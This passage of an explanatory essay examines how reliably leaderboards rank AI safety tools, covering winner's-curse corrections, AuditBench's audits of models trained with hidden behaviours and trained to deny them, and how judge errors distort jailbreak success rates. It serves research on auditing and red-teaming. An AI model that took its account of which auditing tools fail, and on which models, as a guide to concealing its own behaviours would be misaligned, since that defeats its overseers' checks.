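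Khosravi and Huo measure evidence by the winnings of imaginary gamblers. For each pair of models, a gambler starts with one unit of money and, on every test item, bets that model A will outscore model B. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The method starts with every possible ordering of the models. It rules out an ordering once the gamblers who bet against it have an average of 20 units, and reports only what the remaining orderings agree on. The method requires a fixed set of models and a score for every model on every item, unless the model has dropped out for good. Leaderboards that keep adding new tools don't meet these conditions.

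### Which tools could be the best?

You can't determine which tool is best from the error bars that many leaderboards print beside each score, for several reasons.

An error bar is meant for a tool chosen before the scores are known, but the winner is chosen because its score is the highest. For a tool that got 21 of its 25 cases right, the simplest 95% error bar (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.70 to 0.98. In the running example, a tool with that score has an expected true hit rate of about 0.70, so its true rate falls below the bar's lower end nearly half the time.

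Overlap between two bars is also a poor test of whether two tools differ. Two scores with equal standard errors are significantly different when they are about 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95% bars overlap until they are 3.9 apart. When the tools were tested on the same cases, the right comparison uses the cases where one succeeded and the other failed, which separate bars don't show.

Finally, a tool is the best only if it is better than every rival. The top-scoring tool may be very likely to be better than any one rival, yet unlikely to be better than all nineteen. In the running example, it is truly the best only about 30% of the time, according to a rough calculation with normal curves.

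A more useful answer is a list of plausible winners, long enough to include the truly best tool with 95% probability. One way to make it, called multiple comparisons with the best, is to keep every tool whose score is within a certain distance of the top score, where the distance depends on the number of rivals. For twenty tools with 25 labels each, the distance is about 0.36. The top score should be about 0.83, so the list would contain every tool above 0.47, or about 17 of the 20. With 100 labels per tool, the list would shrink to about 11 tools, and with 400 to about 4. If the tools were tested on the same cases and the chance errors in their scores had a correlation of 0.5, 25 labels per tool would leave 14 or 15 plausible winners instead of 17.

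The method can rule out a few tools even when no full ranking is possible. It only requires testing whether each tool is worse than the best one, while a full ranking requires determining the order of every pair.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied this method to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. When the researchers drew new samples of test prompts, the reported winner was the best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The lists of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models and included the best one at least 95% of the time, as intended.

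A winner may still be a good choice despite a figure of 0%, because the test counts it as wrong if another model is better by even a tenth of a point, which will happen often when many models are close. A winner that isn't the best can still be much better than a random choice, as the top-scoring auditing tool is on average.

Lists of plausible winners can also be very short. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) used another method to build one from Chatbot Arena votes, and the list contained only one model. The method allows for luck in which votes came in, but it assumes that those votes are a fair sample. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes, chosen for maximum effect, was enough to change the top model. The two results are compatible, because chance would almost never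 remove exactly those votes. But somebody who wanted to change the winner might need to influence only a few votes.

Some leaderboards have begun to show this kind of uncertainty. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which shows the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' error bars. This is easy to understand, but using a separate interval for each model can make the rank ranges wider than necessary. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, a method of this type generally gave much wider ranges than their own method based on differences.

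### How large is the luck on real leaderboards?

Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate the winner's curse on actual leaderboards. This method treats the benchmark's tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have included. For each draw, they pick tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and rank the models on them. They then compare the winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess over thousands of draws estimates how much picking a winner inflates its score.

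The unusual part of their method is that each draw contains fewer tasks than the benchmark. For a benchmark with N tasks, they draw m = N^0.9, which is 268 tasks when N is 500. The correction for the model in position k is

correction = √(m/N) × average of (score on the drawn tasks − score on all tasks), for whichever model comes k-th in each draw

Drawing fewer tasks deals with the problem that affected the simulated ranks. Suppose two models are equally good, but one is a point ahead by luck. With full-sized draws, the simulation counts that point as a real advantage, so the same model wins too often and the estimated inflation is too small. Smaller draws are noisier, so an accidental lead matters less and close competitors swap places more often. The added noise also makes the inflation larger than on the real benchmark, which multiplying by √(m/N) corrects.

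Xu and colleagues checked this in a simulation where they knew each model's true score. On average, full-sized draws removed about 68% of the amount by which the winner's score was overstated, and the smaller draws removed about 85%. Both removed more than a simple form of shrinkage did.

The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was above 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The researchers also recorded each model's rank in every draw and used the middle 80% of those ranks as its range. They then went down the leaderboard, grouping models together as long as all their ranges shared at least one rank. The leading group had more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The table gives six examples.

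| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.81 | 67.91 | 4 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
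| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two largest corrections are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. But the gap between the top models matters too. The telecom test has a clear leader and needs almost no correction, while the top two models on WildBench are too close to separate even with nearly a thousand tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, where AI systems have to fix problems in real software projects, is the most detailed case. In a February 2026 snapshot, two entries were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry did in 26.4%. Each of the two leaders could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

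The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because the previous record also contained some luck, so the gap between two records is less inflated than either score. Even so, many of these records are poor evidence that the new leader was better than the old one.

The size of the leading group depends on choices that have no single right answer. The group grows from 13 entries to 24 if the ranges cover 95% of the draws instead of 80%. It shrinks to 4 if problems from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together. The score correction barely changes in that case, so it seems more robust than the grouping.

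In another test, which used only real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half, and scored the winner on the other. The second half wasn't used to choose the winner, so the winner's score there has no winner's curse. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, with 200 splits of each, the winner's score on the first half was wrong by 2.38 points. The correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

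These are average errors, and the correction improves any single winner's score much less. In the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error of one winner's score (the root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which only more tasks can reduce.

The method can also correct too much when one model is well ahead. With two models whose true scores are 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the winner's score is too high by less than 0.01 percentage points on average, but the method subtracts about 0.18. It works much better with true scores of 50% and 50.5%, where it cuts the overstatement from 1.23 points to 0.22. The worse model still wins 43% of the time, which no correction to the scores can change.

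All of this concerns luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues treat each model's answers and each judge's verdicts as fixed, so their figures leave out the variation from rerunning the models or the judges. The figures also don't account for models having seen the test questions in training, or for developers reporting only their best results.

### What carries over to safety tools?

Both *The Leaderboard Lottery* and the study by Xu and colleagues rank general language models. Safety tools differ from those models in ways that could make luck matter more or less.

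The clearest difference between ranking language models and ranking safety tools is the number of labels. A score near 79% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of just under 2 percentage points, while a safety tool's score on 25 labels has a standard error of about 10. A gap large enough to rank two language models is therefore almost no evidence of which of two such tools is better.

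The half-split test gives some direct evidence about records this short, because each half of the two 50-task benchmarks had 25 tasks, as many as each tool has labels in the running example. On those halves, the winner's score was too high by 7.8 points for LiveBench's instruction-following test and 4.4 points for the airline test. The correction helped but was far from exact, leaving the first score 3.2 points too high and the second 1.6 points too low.

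These overstatements are smaller than the 14 points in the running example, probably in part because the language models faced the same tasks, and so shared some of their luck, and because the airline test had only seven competitors.

Safety leaderboards also often have few entries, which limits the winner's curse. If the four attack services in *GreyZone* each had a 50% chance of success on each of its 46 scenarios, with independent results, the top one would score about 0.58 on average. Luck would inflate the top score much less than it would among twenty equal competitors, but the gap could still look like a meaningful lead.

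Similar tools also share luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studied how to choose the best prompt for a language model using 20 to 200 test items, which is close to the number of labels that safety tools have. The winner's curse reached 8.8 points when the researchers chose among 100 prompts on 100 items. But the prompts tended to succeed and fail on the same items, so a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so badly that making no correction would have been better. Auditing tools that use the same language model as their investigator may be similar in the same way, so a leaderboard could have far fewer independent chances to get lucky than it has rows.

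The real differences between safety tools are harder to estimate. Language models near the top of a popular benchmark often have similar scores because many companies compete on it. Safety tools are newer and use more varied methods, so some may be far better than others. If so, even 25 labels could separate the good tools from the useless ones, though probably not the best from the second best. The only way to estimate how much the tools differ is from the spread of their scores, and that estimate is rough when there are few tools.

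The form of the records may be the biggest obstacle to using these methods. The bootstrap needs a verdict from every tool on every case. A tester can get these verdicts by planting behaviours in models and running every tool on every model, but user votes and confirmed incidents cover different cases for each tool. If one tool's users bring it harder cases, it will score lower for a reason other than luck, and more labels of the same kind won't correct this.

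If a complete table exists, whoever compiles the leaderboard can run the shuffling test and publish a list of plausible winners with little extra work, because neither needs new labels. For twenty tools with 25 labels each, the list would be long, but a buyer could still learn from it that about three of the tools are unlikely to be the best and that the labels aren't enough to choose among the rest.

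## What does a benchmark of auditing tools show about its own ranking?

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested every auditing tool 16 times on each of their 56 models, which gave them a complete table of results that most safety leaderboards lack. Their ranking is good evidence that one kind of tool works better than the others on these models, but much weaker evidence about which single tool is best, because the 56 models have only 14 hidden behaviours between them.

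### How AuditBench scores a tool

Each model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, trained to have one hidden behaviour. Some behaviours, like flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one behaviour is to invent citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents per behaviour about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. A standing instruction then tells each model in this second group that it is PRISM-4.

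Many of these models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported when they announced the benchmark in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. The researchers therefore trained every model to hide its behaviour, again in two ways. Some models only imitated good denials, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, using a method called KTO, which makes models harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

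The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025. In every configuration, it can chat with the model it is auditing. The default agent can do only that, and each of the twelve other configurations adds one tool. The investigator makes its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words). Another language model, which can make mistakes, then judges whether any guess is right. Each of the 13 configurations gets 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

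| What the investigator has besides chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion: the model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling: the model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
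| Petri: transcripts from a separate automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering: a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3 |

"Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, tries them all on the audited model and returns the answers. Otherwise, the investigator has to come up with each prompt itself. The table leaves out four other white-box tools, which, like honesty steering, work on the model's internal activity. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs.

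### How many independent tests are 896 runs?

If all 896 runs were independent, a success rate near one half would have a standard error of √(0.25/896), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 5-point gap between two tools would then be barely significant.

But different runs test the same models, and different models have the same behaviours. The default agent found the animal welfare behaviour, in which a model withholds information that might help a user harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It found deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The behaviour being tested predicts a run's result fairly well, so another run on the same behaviour adds little information.

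More runs give a more precise score for these 56 models, but a buyer wants to know how a tool will do on models with other faults. For that purpose, the sample is the 14 behaviours, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the tool's average success rates on each behaviour, divided by √14. If that standard deviation is 30 points, a reasonable assumption for an agent that succeeds 94% of the time on one behaviour and 27% on another, the standard error is 30/√14, or 8.0 points, almost five times the naive figure.

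Survey statisticians express the same loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per behaviour (64), and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between behaviours. A standard deviation of 30 points corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35, which gives a design effect of about 23. Dividing 896 by 23 gives an effective sample size of about 39, so a tool's AuditBench score may be only about as precise as one based on 39 independent labels, compared with 25 in the running example. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the effective sample size would be about 88 and the standard error 5.3 points.

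*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked how well this kind of calculation predicts the spread of real scores on benchmarks including GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of the same school mathematics problem from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% error bars were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% with ten.

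The loss depends heavily on what the problems have in common. Templates explained about three quarters of the variation on GSM-Symbolic, but on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, a task's project typically explained only 3% to 4%. A value of ρ from one benchmark therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and the 0.35 for AuditBench is only as reliable as the assumed 30 points. Anyone with the results for each model could estimate ρ from them instead.

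Ten times as many runs on the same models would reduce the standard error only from 8.0 points to about 7.9. Spreading the existing 896 runs over 28 behaviours instead of 14 would reduce it to about 5.7. New behaviours take a lot of work, though, because someone has to invent each one, train models to show it and check that the training worked.

With so few behaviours, the standard error is uncertain. A common method is to resample whole groups, but Qiu found that this gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier evaluations or from a pilot with at least 15 sources instead. For 14 behaviours, a simple precaution is to use Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty by requiring a difference of 2.16 standard errors instead of 1.96.

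### A clear lead over the default agent, but no clear winner

All the tools were tested on the same behaviours, so much of the luck is common to them and cancels out when two tools are compared. The comparison therefore has less than the full 8-point error. Its precision depends on how much the difference between the two tools varies from one behaviour to another. With 14 behaviours, an average difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.58 (2.16/√14) times the standard deviation of those differences.

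For each comparison, the table applies this rule in reverse to show how much the difference could vary between behaviours before the result stopped being significant.

| Comparison | Average difference (points) | Largest standard deviation that leaves it significant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion over default | 22.5 | 39 |
| Scaffolded prefilling over default | 16.1 | 28 |
| Default over honesty steering | 13.2 | 23 |
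| Scaffolded text completion over scaffolded user sampling | 4.8 | 8 |
| Default over Petri | 4.6 | 8 |
| Scaffolded user sampling over scaffolded prefilling | 1.6 | 3 |

The counts for two behaviours are enough to show that Petri could be as good as the default agent on behaviours in general, despite its lower average. An investigator with Petri's transcripts found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, 38 percentage points more often than the default agent, and the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64, 36 points less often. Even if Petri's difference from the default agent were the same on all twelve other behaviours, the standard deviation of these differences would be almost 15 points, well above the limit of 8.

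The lead of scaffolded text completion over the default agent is much safer, since it would hold with a standard deviation of up to 39 points. The pattern across tools also supports it, as all three scaffolded tools gained at least 16 points, while the same tools without scaffolding gained nothing. The researchers built the scaffolded tools as a group instead of selecting them afterwards for their high scores, so the winner's curse affects this comparison less than it affects the top tool's score. But all three tools were tested on the same 14 behaviours, so their results aren't three independent confirmations.

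The order within the scaffolded group may be due to chance. For text completion to be significantly better than user sampling, the standard deviation of the difference between them across behaviours would have to be at most 8 points, which seems unlikely for tools that work so differently. If it were 20 points, three equally good tools would finish about 6 points apart on average, from first to third, and the actual gap is 6.4.

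Text completion is probably the best of the three on these 56 models. Luck in the runs is the only source of error that matters for that claim, and the 4.8-point lead is about twice its standard error. A researcher who wants to audit the same models again could reasonably start with text completion.

### How the order changes with the models

An overall average also depends on how many models of each type the benchmark includes. AuditBench gives each of its four combinations of training methods equal weight, and the scaffolded tools do far better on some combinations than on others.

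Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in models trained on documents and trained to imitate denials, and 82.6% in those trained with KTO instead of imitation. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% in models trained on transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can write more of them when it completes text, and those documents describe the hidden behaviour. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may leave no such descriptions.

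The hardest group contains the 14 models that were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. No tool beat the default agent on them by more than 2.1 points. Each score in this group comes from 224 runs, so luck in the runs alone probably gives it a standard error of around 2 points. If none of the twelve tools made any difference, the best would still be expected to finish about 3 points ahead of the default agent. These results are therefore no evidence that any tool helps. Several tools lowered the score, apparently because their output sent the investigator after false leads.

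A newer method shows the same dependence. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests tools that compare a trained model with a reference model. One of these tools did substantially better than the best earlier methods on AuditBench models trained on documents, but stayed close to the default level on models trained on transcripts. A benchmark with only one type of model would have overstated or understated how well the tool works, depending on the type.

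Nobody knows which type is closer to a dangerous model that a company might train by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing tools on many types. A user who expects hard cases should look at the results for the hard group, even though they are less precise because they come from a quarter of the runs.

The investigator can also change the ranking. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had user sampling without scaffolding, it typically used the tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. When it could write the beginning of the audited model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps by taking these decisions away from the investigator. A more capable investigator might make them well, which would shrink the advantage of scaffolded tools. AuditBench's scores measure a tool and an investigator together,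 so a company with a newer investigator could get a different ranking.

### What happened when the researchers fixed a mistake

The current results are the second set. After publishing the first, the researchers had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of them, the audited model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Almost all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

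The same two tools lead in the corrected results as in the original ones. In March, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion were the best two, both above 50%, with the default agent at about 37%. The default agent is now at 35.5%, a change small enough to be chance variation between runs.

The top score moved more. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a 53% success rate for the best earlier tool. The paper appeared in April, before the corrected results, in which scaffolded text completion reached 58.0%. If both figures used the same method, scaffolded text completion gained at least about 5 points, as much as its lead over second place. The mistake may also have affected some tools more than others. For example, user sampling gets a model to write the user's messages, which the faulty models already did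 without any tool.

Standard errors don't reflect this kind of error, because every run on a faulty model shares it. The researchers found it by reading transcripts with the help of a language model.

Shenoy and colleagues introduced a new tool, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with it, the best result on AuditBench by 6 points. The lead would be 1 point against the corrected 58.0%, and even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the 59% probably comes from the uncorrected models. Both leads are smaller than the sampling error from having only 14 behaviours.

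The new tool also shows how the scoring rule can affect a ranking. On AuditBench, one right guess in ten is enough, so the wrong guesses don't lower a tool's score. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their tool has a high rate of false alarms and often reports behaviours from its own training examples that the audited model doesn't have. A company whose staff had to investigate every report might prefer a tool with a lower score and fewer false alarms.

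When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, one commenter took the weak results of white-box tools in the first ranking as a substantial reason for pessimism about using such tools in audits. Another replied that the results are mostly evidence against the current tools, since there are many other ways to use a model's internal activity. The reply seems right, because five white-box tools built by one team are a small sample of what is possible, and the tool that reached 59% a month later also requires access to the model's weights.

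### Case studies and the models used for development

Research papers often illustrate a ranking with cases where a tool made a large difference. AuditBench reports one such case, in which the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a tool and 1 of 16 without it. Taken alone, this is fairly strong evidence that the tool helped. If the tool made no difference, the nine successes would split at least this unevenly in its favour only about 0.8% of the time.

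However, with 12 tools and 56 models, the researchers had 672 such comparisons to choose from. Luck alone could produce up to five results like this one. The number is probably lower, because the investigator almost always succeeds on some models and almost never on others. The case illustrates well how the tool can help, but it is weak evidence of how often the tool does so.

An earlier version of the paper had an even weaker example. It credited sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, with revealing a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 3 of 16 runs with this tool and in none without it. If the tool made no difference, all three successes would come from runs that used it about 11% of the time. On the same model, the investigator succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which describe a model's internal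 activity in words, and 16 times with scaffolded user sampling.

Some differences in performance are too large to be luck. The default agent rarely noticed the models' habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 on a model trained on transcripts.

The model in the sparse autoencoder example was also one of 12 that the researchers set aside for developing their tools. They used these models, which cover six of the 14 behaviours, to try out settings such as the strength of steering and the threshold for filtering out noise. The final averages cover all 56 models, including these 12. Another 12 models share a behaviour with the development models but, unlike them, went through KTO. In total, 24 of the 56 models have a behaviour that the researchers worked with while improving their tools.

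This probably favours the tools over the default agent, which needed no tuning. If development raised a tool's success rate by 10 points on the 12 models, its overall average would rise by 2.1 points, or by 4.3 points if the benefit extended to all 24. That is too little to explain a lead of 22.5 points, but it could account for most of the gap between first and second place if one tool benefited and the other didn't.

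Qiu made a similar mistake and corrected it. The GSM-Symbolic templates have several difficulty levels, and templates at different levels often derive from the same original question. Qiu first separated the pilot data from the test data within each level, so most of the original questions in the pilot also appeared in the test data. Separating the data by original question left the main results almost unchanged, but the error bars for a second measure, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, turned out to be less reliable than they had seemed. For AuditBench, the equivalent check would be to rank the tools again on the 32 models with the other eight behaviours, though that ranking would be even less precise.

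### A low average can hide a useful tool

Petri scored below the default agent overall, but it found deference to users more than twice as often. Deference tends to appear over several exchanges, and Petri holds long conversations, while the default agent often asks a single question. Petri's default scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve, so Petri's low average may partly reflect a poor match between those scenarios and the benchmark.

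Suppose a team has run one audit with the default agent and can run one more. On the animal-welfare and deference behaviours, one default audit succeeds about 60% of the time on average. If the results of separate audits are independent, repeating it would raise the chance that at least one audit succeeds to about 73%, and using Petri for the second audit would raise it to about 85%. Two Petri audits would do about as well as one of each on these two behaviours, but on the other twelve, Petri trails the default agent by an average of 5 or 6 points.

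These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers chose the two behaviours to show a contrast. A second audit also adds ten more guesses, and so more false alarms to investigate.

Giving one investigator both Petri's transcripts and the ability to chat with the model can be worse than running two separate investigators and combining their reports. The investigator with both found the animal-welfare behaviour much less often than the default agent, which could also chat with the model. It relied too heavily on what Petri had found and explored less on its own.

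A team choosing a second tool should look at how often it succeeds where the first one fails. Activation oracles compare very well with the default agent on the model that opposed AI regulation, but they would add nothing there for a team that already uses scaffolded user sampling, which succeeded in every run. A team that relies on scaffolded text completion needs help mainly with models trained on transcripts. Text completion will regularly miss only some of the 14 behaviours, so a ranking of second tools would rest on even fewer behaviours than the ranking of first tools.

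## What happens to a ranking when the labels are wrong?

The calculations so far assumed that every label is correct, but real labels contain mistakes, especially when a model judge assigns them. If a labeller makes the same mistakes with every tool, the ranking becomes less reliable, but more labels can make up for that. If the mistakes favour some tools over others, the ranking can be wrong no matter how many labels there are.

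### Errors that affect every tool equally

A labeller's sensitivity is the share of a tool's right answers that the labeller marks as right, and its specificity is the share of the tool's wrong answers that it marks as wrong. For a red-team tool, a right answer is an output that really is harmful, so a labeller with low specificity gives the tool credit for many harmless outputs.

A tool with a true hit rate of p gets credit for most of its right answers and some of its wrong ones:

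observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose one judge labels all the cases in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A tool with a true hit rate of p then has an observed rate of 0.2 + 0.7p. The average tool's rate hardly changes, from 0.60 to 0.62. But tools with true hit rates of 0.50 and 0.70 have observed rates of 0.55 and 0.69, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. The factor 0.7 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

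The spread of the tools' rates shrinks by the same factor, from a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.056, while sampling error stays almost the same. Reliability therefore falls from about 0.41 to 0.25. The top score among twenty tools should still be about 0.83, so nobody could detect the drop in reliability from that score. But the expected true hit rate of the top-scoring tool falls from about 0.70 to 0.68.

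Restoring a reliability of 0.41 would take about 51 labels per tool instead of 25. If J is above zero, a better tool still has a higher observed rate, so enough labels of this quality would put the tools in the right order.

### Errors that favour some tools

Now suppose that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for two tools but different specificities. Tool A has a true hit rate of 0.50, and the judge's specificity for it is only 0.6, perhaps because its reports are vague and the judge reads them generously. Tool B has a true hit rate of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.9. Their observed rates are

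tool A: 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.65

tool B: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.58

Tool A, the worse tool, is likely to look better, and adding labels makes this more likely. It comes out ahead about 70% of the time with 25 labels per tool and about 98% of the time with 400.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes the distortion using each tool's net error, which is false alarms minus misses as a share of all cases. Tool A's net error is 0.20 − 0.05, or +0.15, and tool B's is 0.04 − 0.06, or −0.02. The difference of 0.17 turns tool B's real lead of 0.10 into an apparent lead of 0.07 for tool A. A single accuracy figure for the judge can't show this, because it averages over the tools.

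Even a judge that is equally accurate for each tool can produce a wrong ranking. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two AI systems, and a judge labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge's labels give a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second if it correctly labels 90% of the harmful outputs and 70% of the harmless ones from the first, but 76% and 84% from the second.

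Crayton looked for this problem in an experiment on how follow-up prompts affect language models' answers to questions about invented cities, films and scientists. The automatic scorer had a good overall F1 score (a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.916. But its false-alarm rate was 2.6% for one kind of prompt (38 cases) and 33.3% for another (21 cases). These samples are small, and the difference is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

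A test on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more false claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model than after a neutral one. The difference was 2.3 points with the reference labels, too small to distinguish from zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both sets of labels. The reference labels came from another language model, so the experiment shows that the choice of labeller changed the result, but not which labeller was right.

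Several things can cause such differences between safety tools. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook an older model's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with models other than that one, Claude 2.1. Some attacks tend to make a model write nonsense, which judges may count as a successful attack. Another team found that its judge had flagged answers that contained no words.

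A judge can also share a model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that grade other models' answers against their own. When the judge and the model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, which makes weak and strong models look closer in accuracy than they are.

The number of attempts per request affects a red-team tool's score even if the judge treats every output alike. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and a request counts as a success if the judge flags any of the tool's attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, a tool that never obtains anything harmful would score 1% with one attempt per request, about 10% with ten and about 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts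 per request and its rival had one scored output.

### How judges compare with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four automatic judges against its 6,642 human labels, using outputs from five attacks on four openly available models. On a set of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. One judge correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

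In one case, the attack with the highest raw success rate came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that humans also considered harmful. The attack that fell to last makes a very large number of attempts, so it has many chances to produce a false alarm.

This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs that the judge missed. To add them, the researchers would also have to divide by the judge's sensitivity. They couldn't estimate it because they labelled only outputs that a first judge had flagged. If that judge missed a larger share of the harmful outputs from some attacks than from others, the corrected ranking could be wrong too.

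The selection also makes the four judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. A harmless output entered the dataset only if one judge had already wrongly flagged it, so other judges were likely to flag it too, while most plain refusals never entered. This kind of selection can have a large effect. Crayton's scorer, for example, had an F1 score of 0.669 on a sample with many difficult cases and 0.916 on a balanced one. But every success counted in a reported attack success rate is a flagged output, so poor accuracy on flagged outputs is still a serious problem.

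The paper's label counts and percentages conflict. It lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer outputs at each higher level of harm. In that case, almost four in five of the first judge's flags were false alarms, compared with about one in five if the percentages were right.

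As a partial remedy, the researchers offer a smaller benchmark limited to the 41 kinds of request that judges handled best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that improvement would probably disappear on new labels through regression to the mean, because the researchers chose the requests for their high accuracy on the same labels. The smaller benchmark also leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

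Wan and colleagues applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 outputs, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every output by hand, marking 48 as harmful and 992 as harmless. The table shows five of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Harmful outputs missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Success rate on Llama 2 (%) | Success rate on Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
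| Human labels | – | – | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 9 | 8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The reported success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, and the lowest and highest are both for the same 520 Llama 3 outputs. Yet all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 outputs, calling 918 harmless and 10 harmful. They disagreed on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 outputs that the human labeller counted as harmful.

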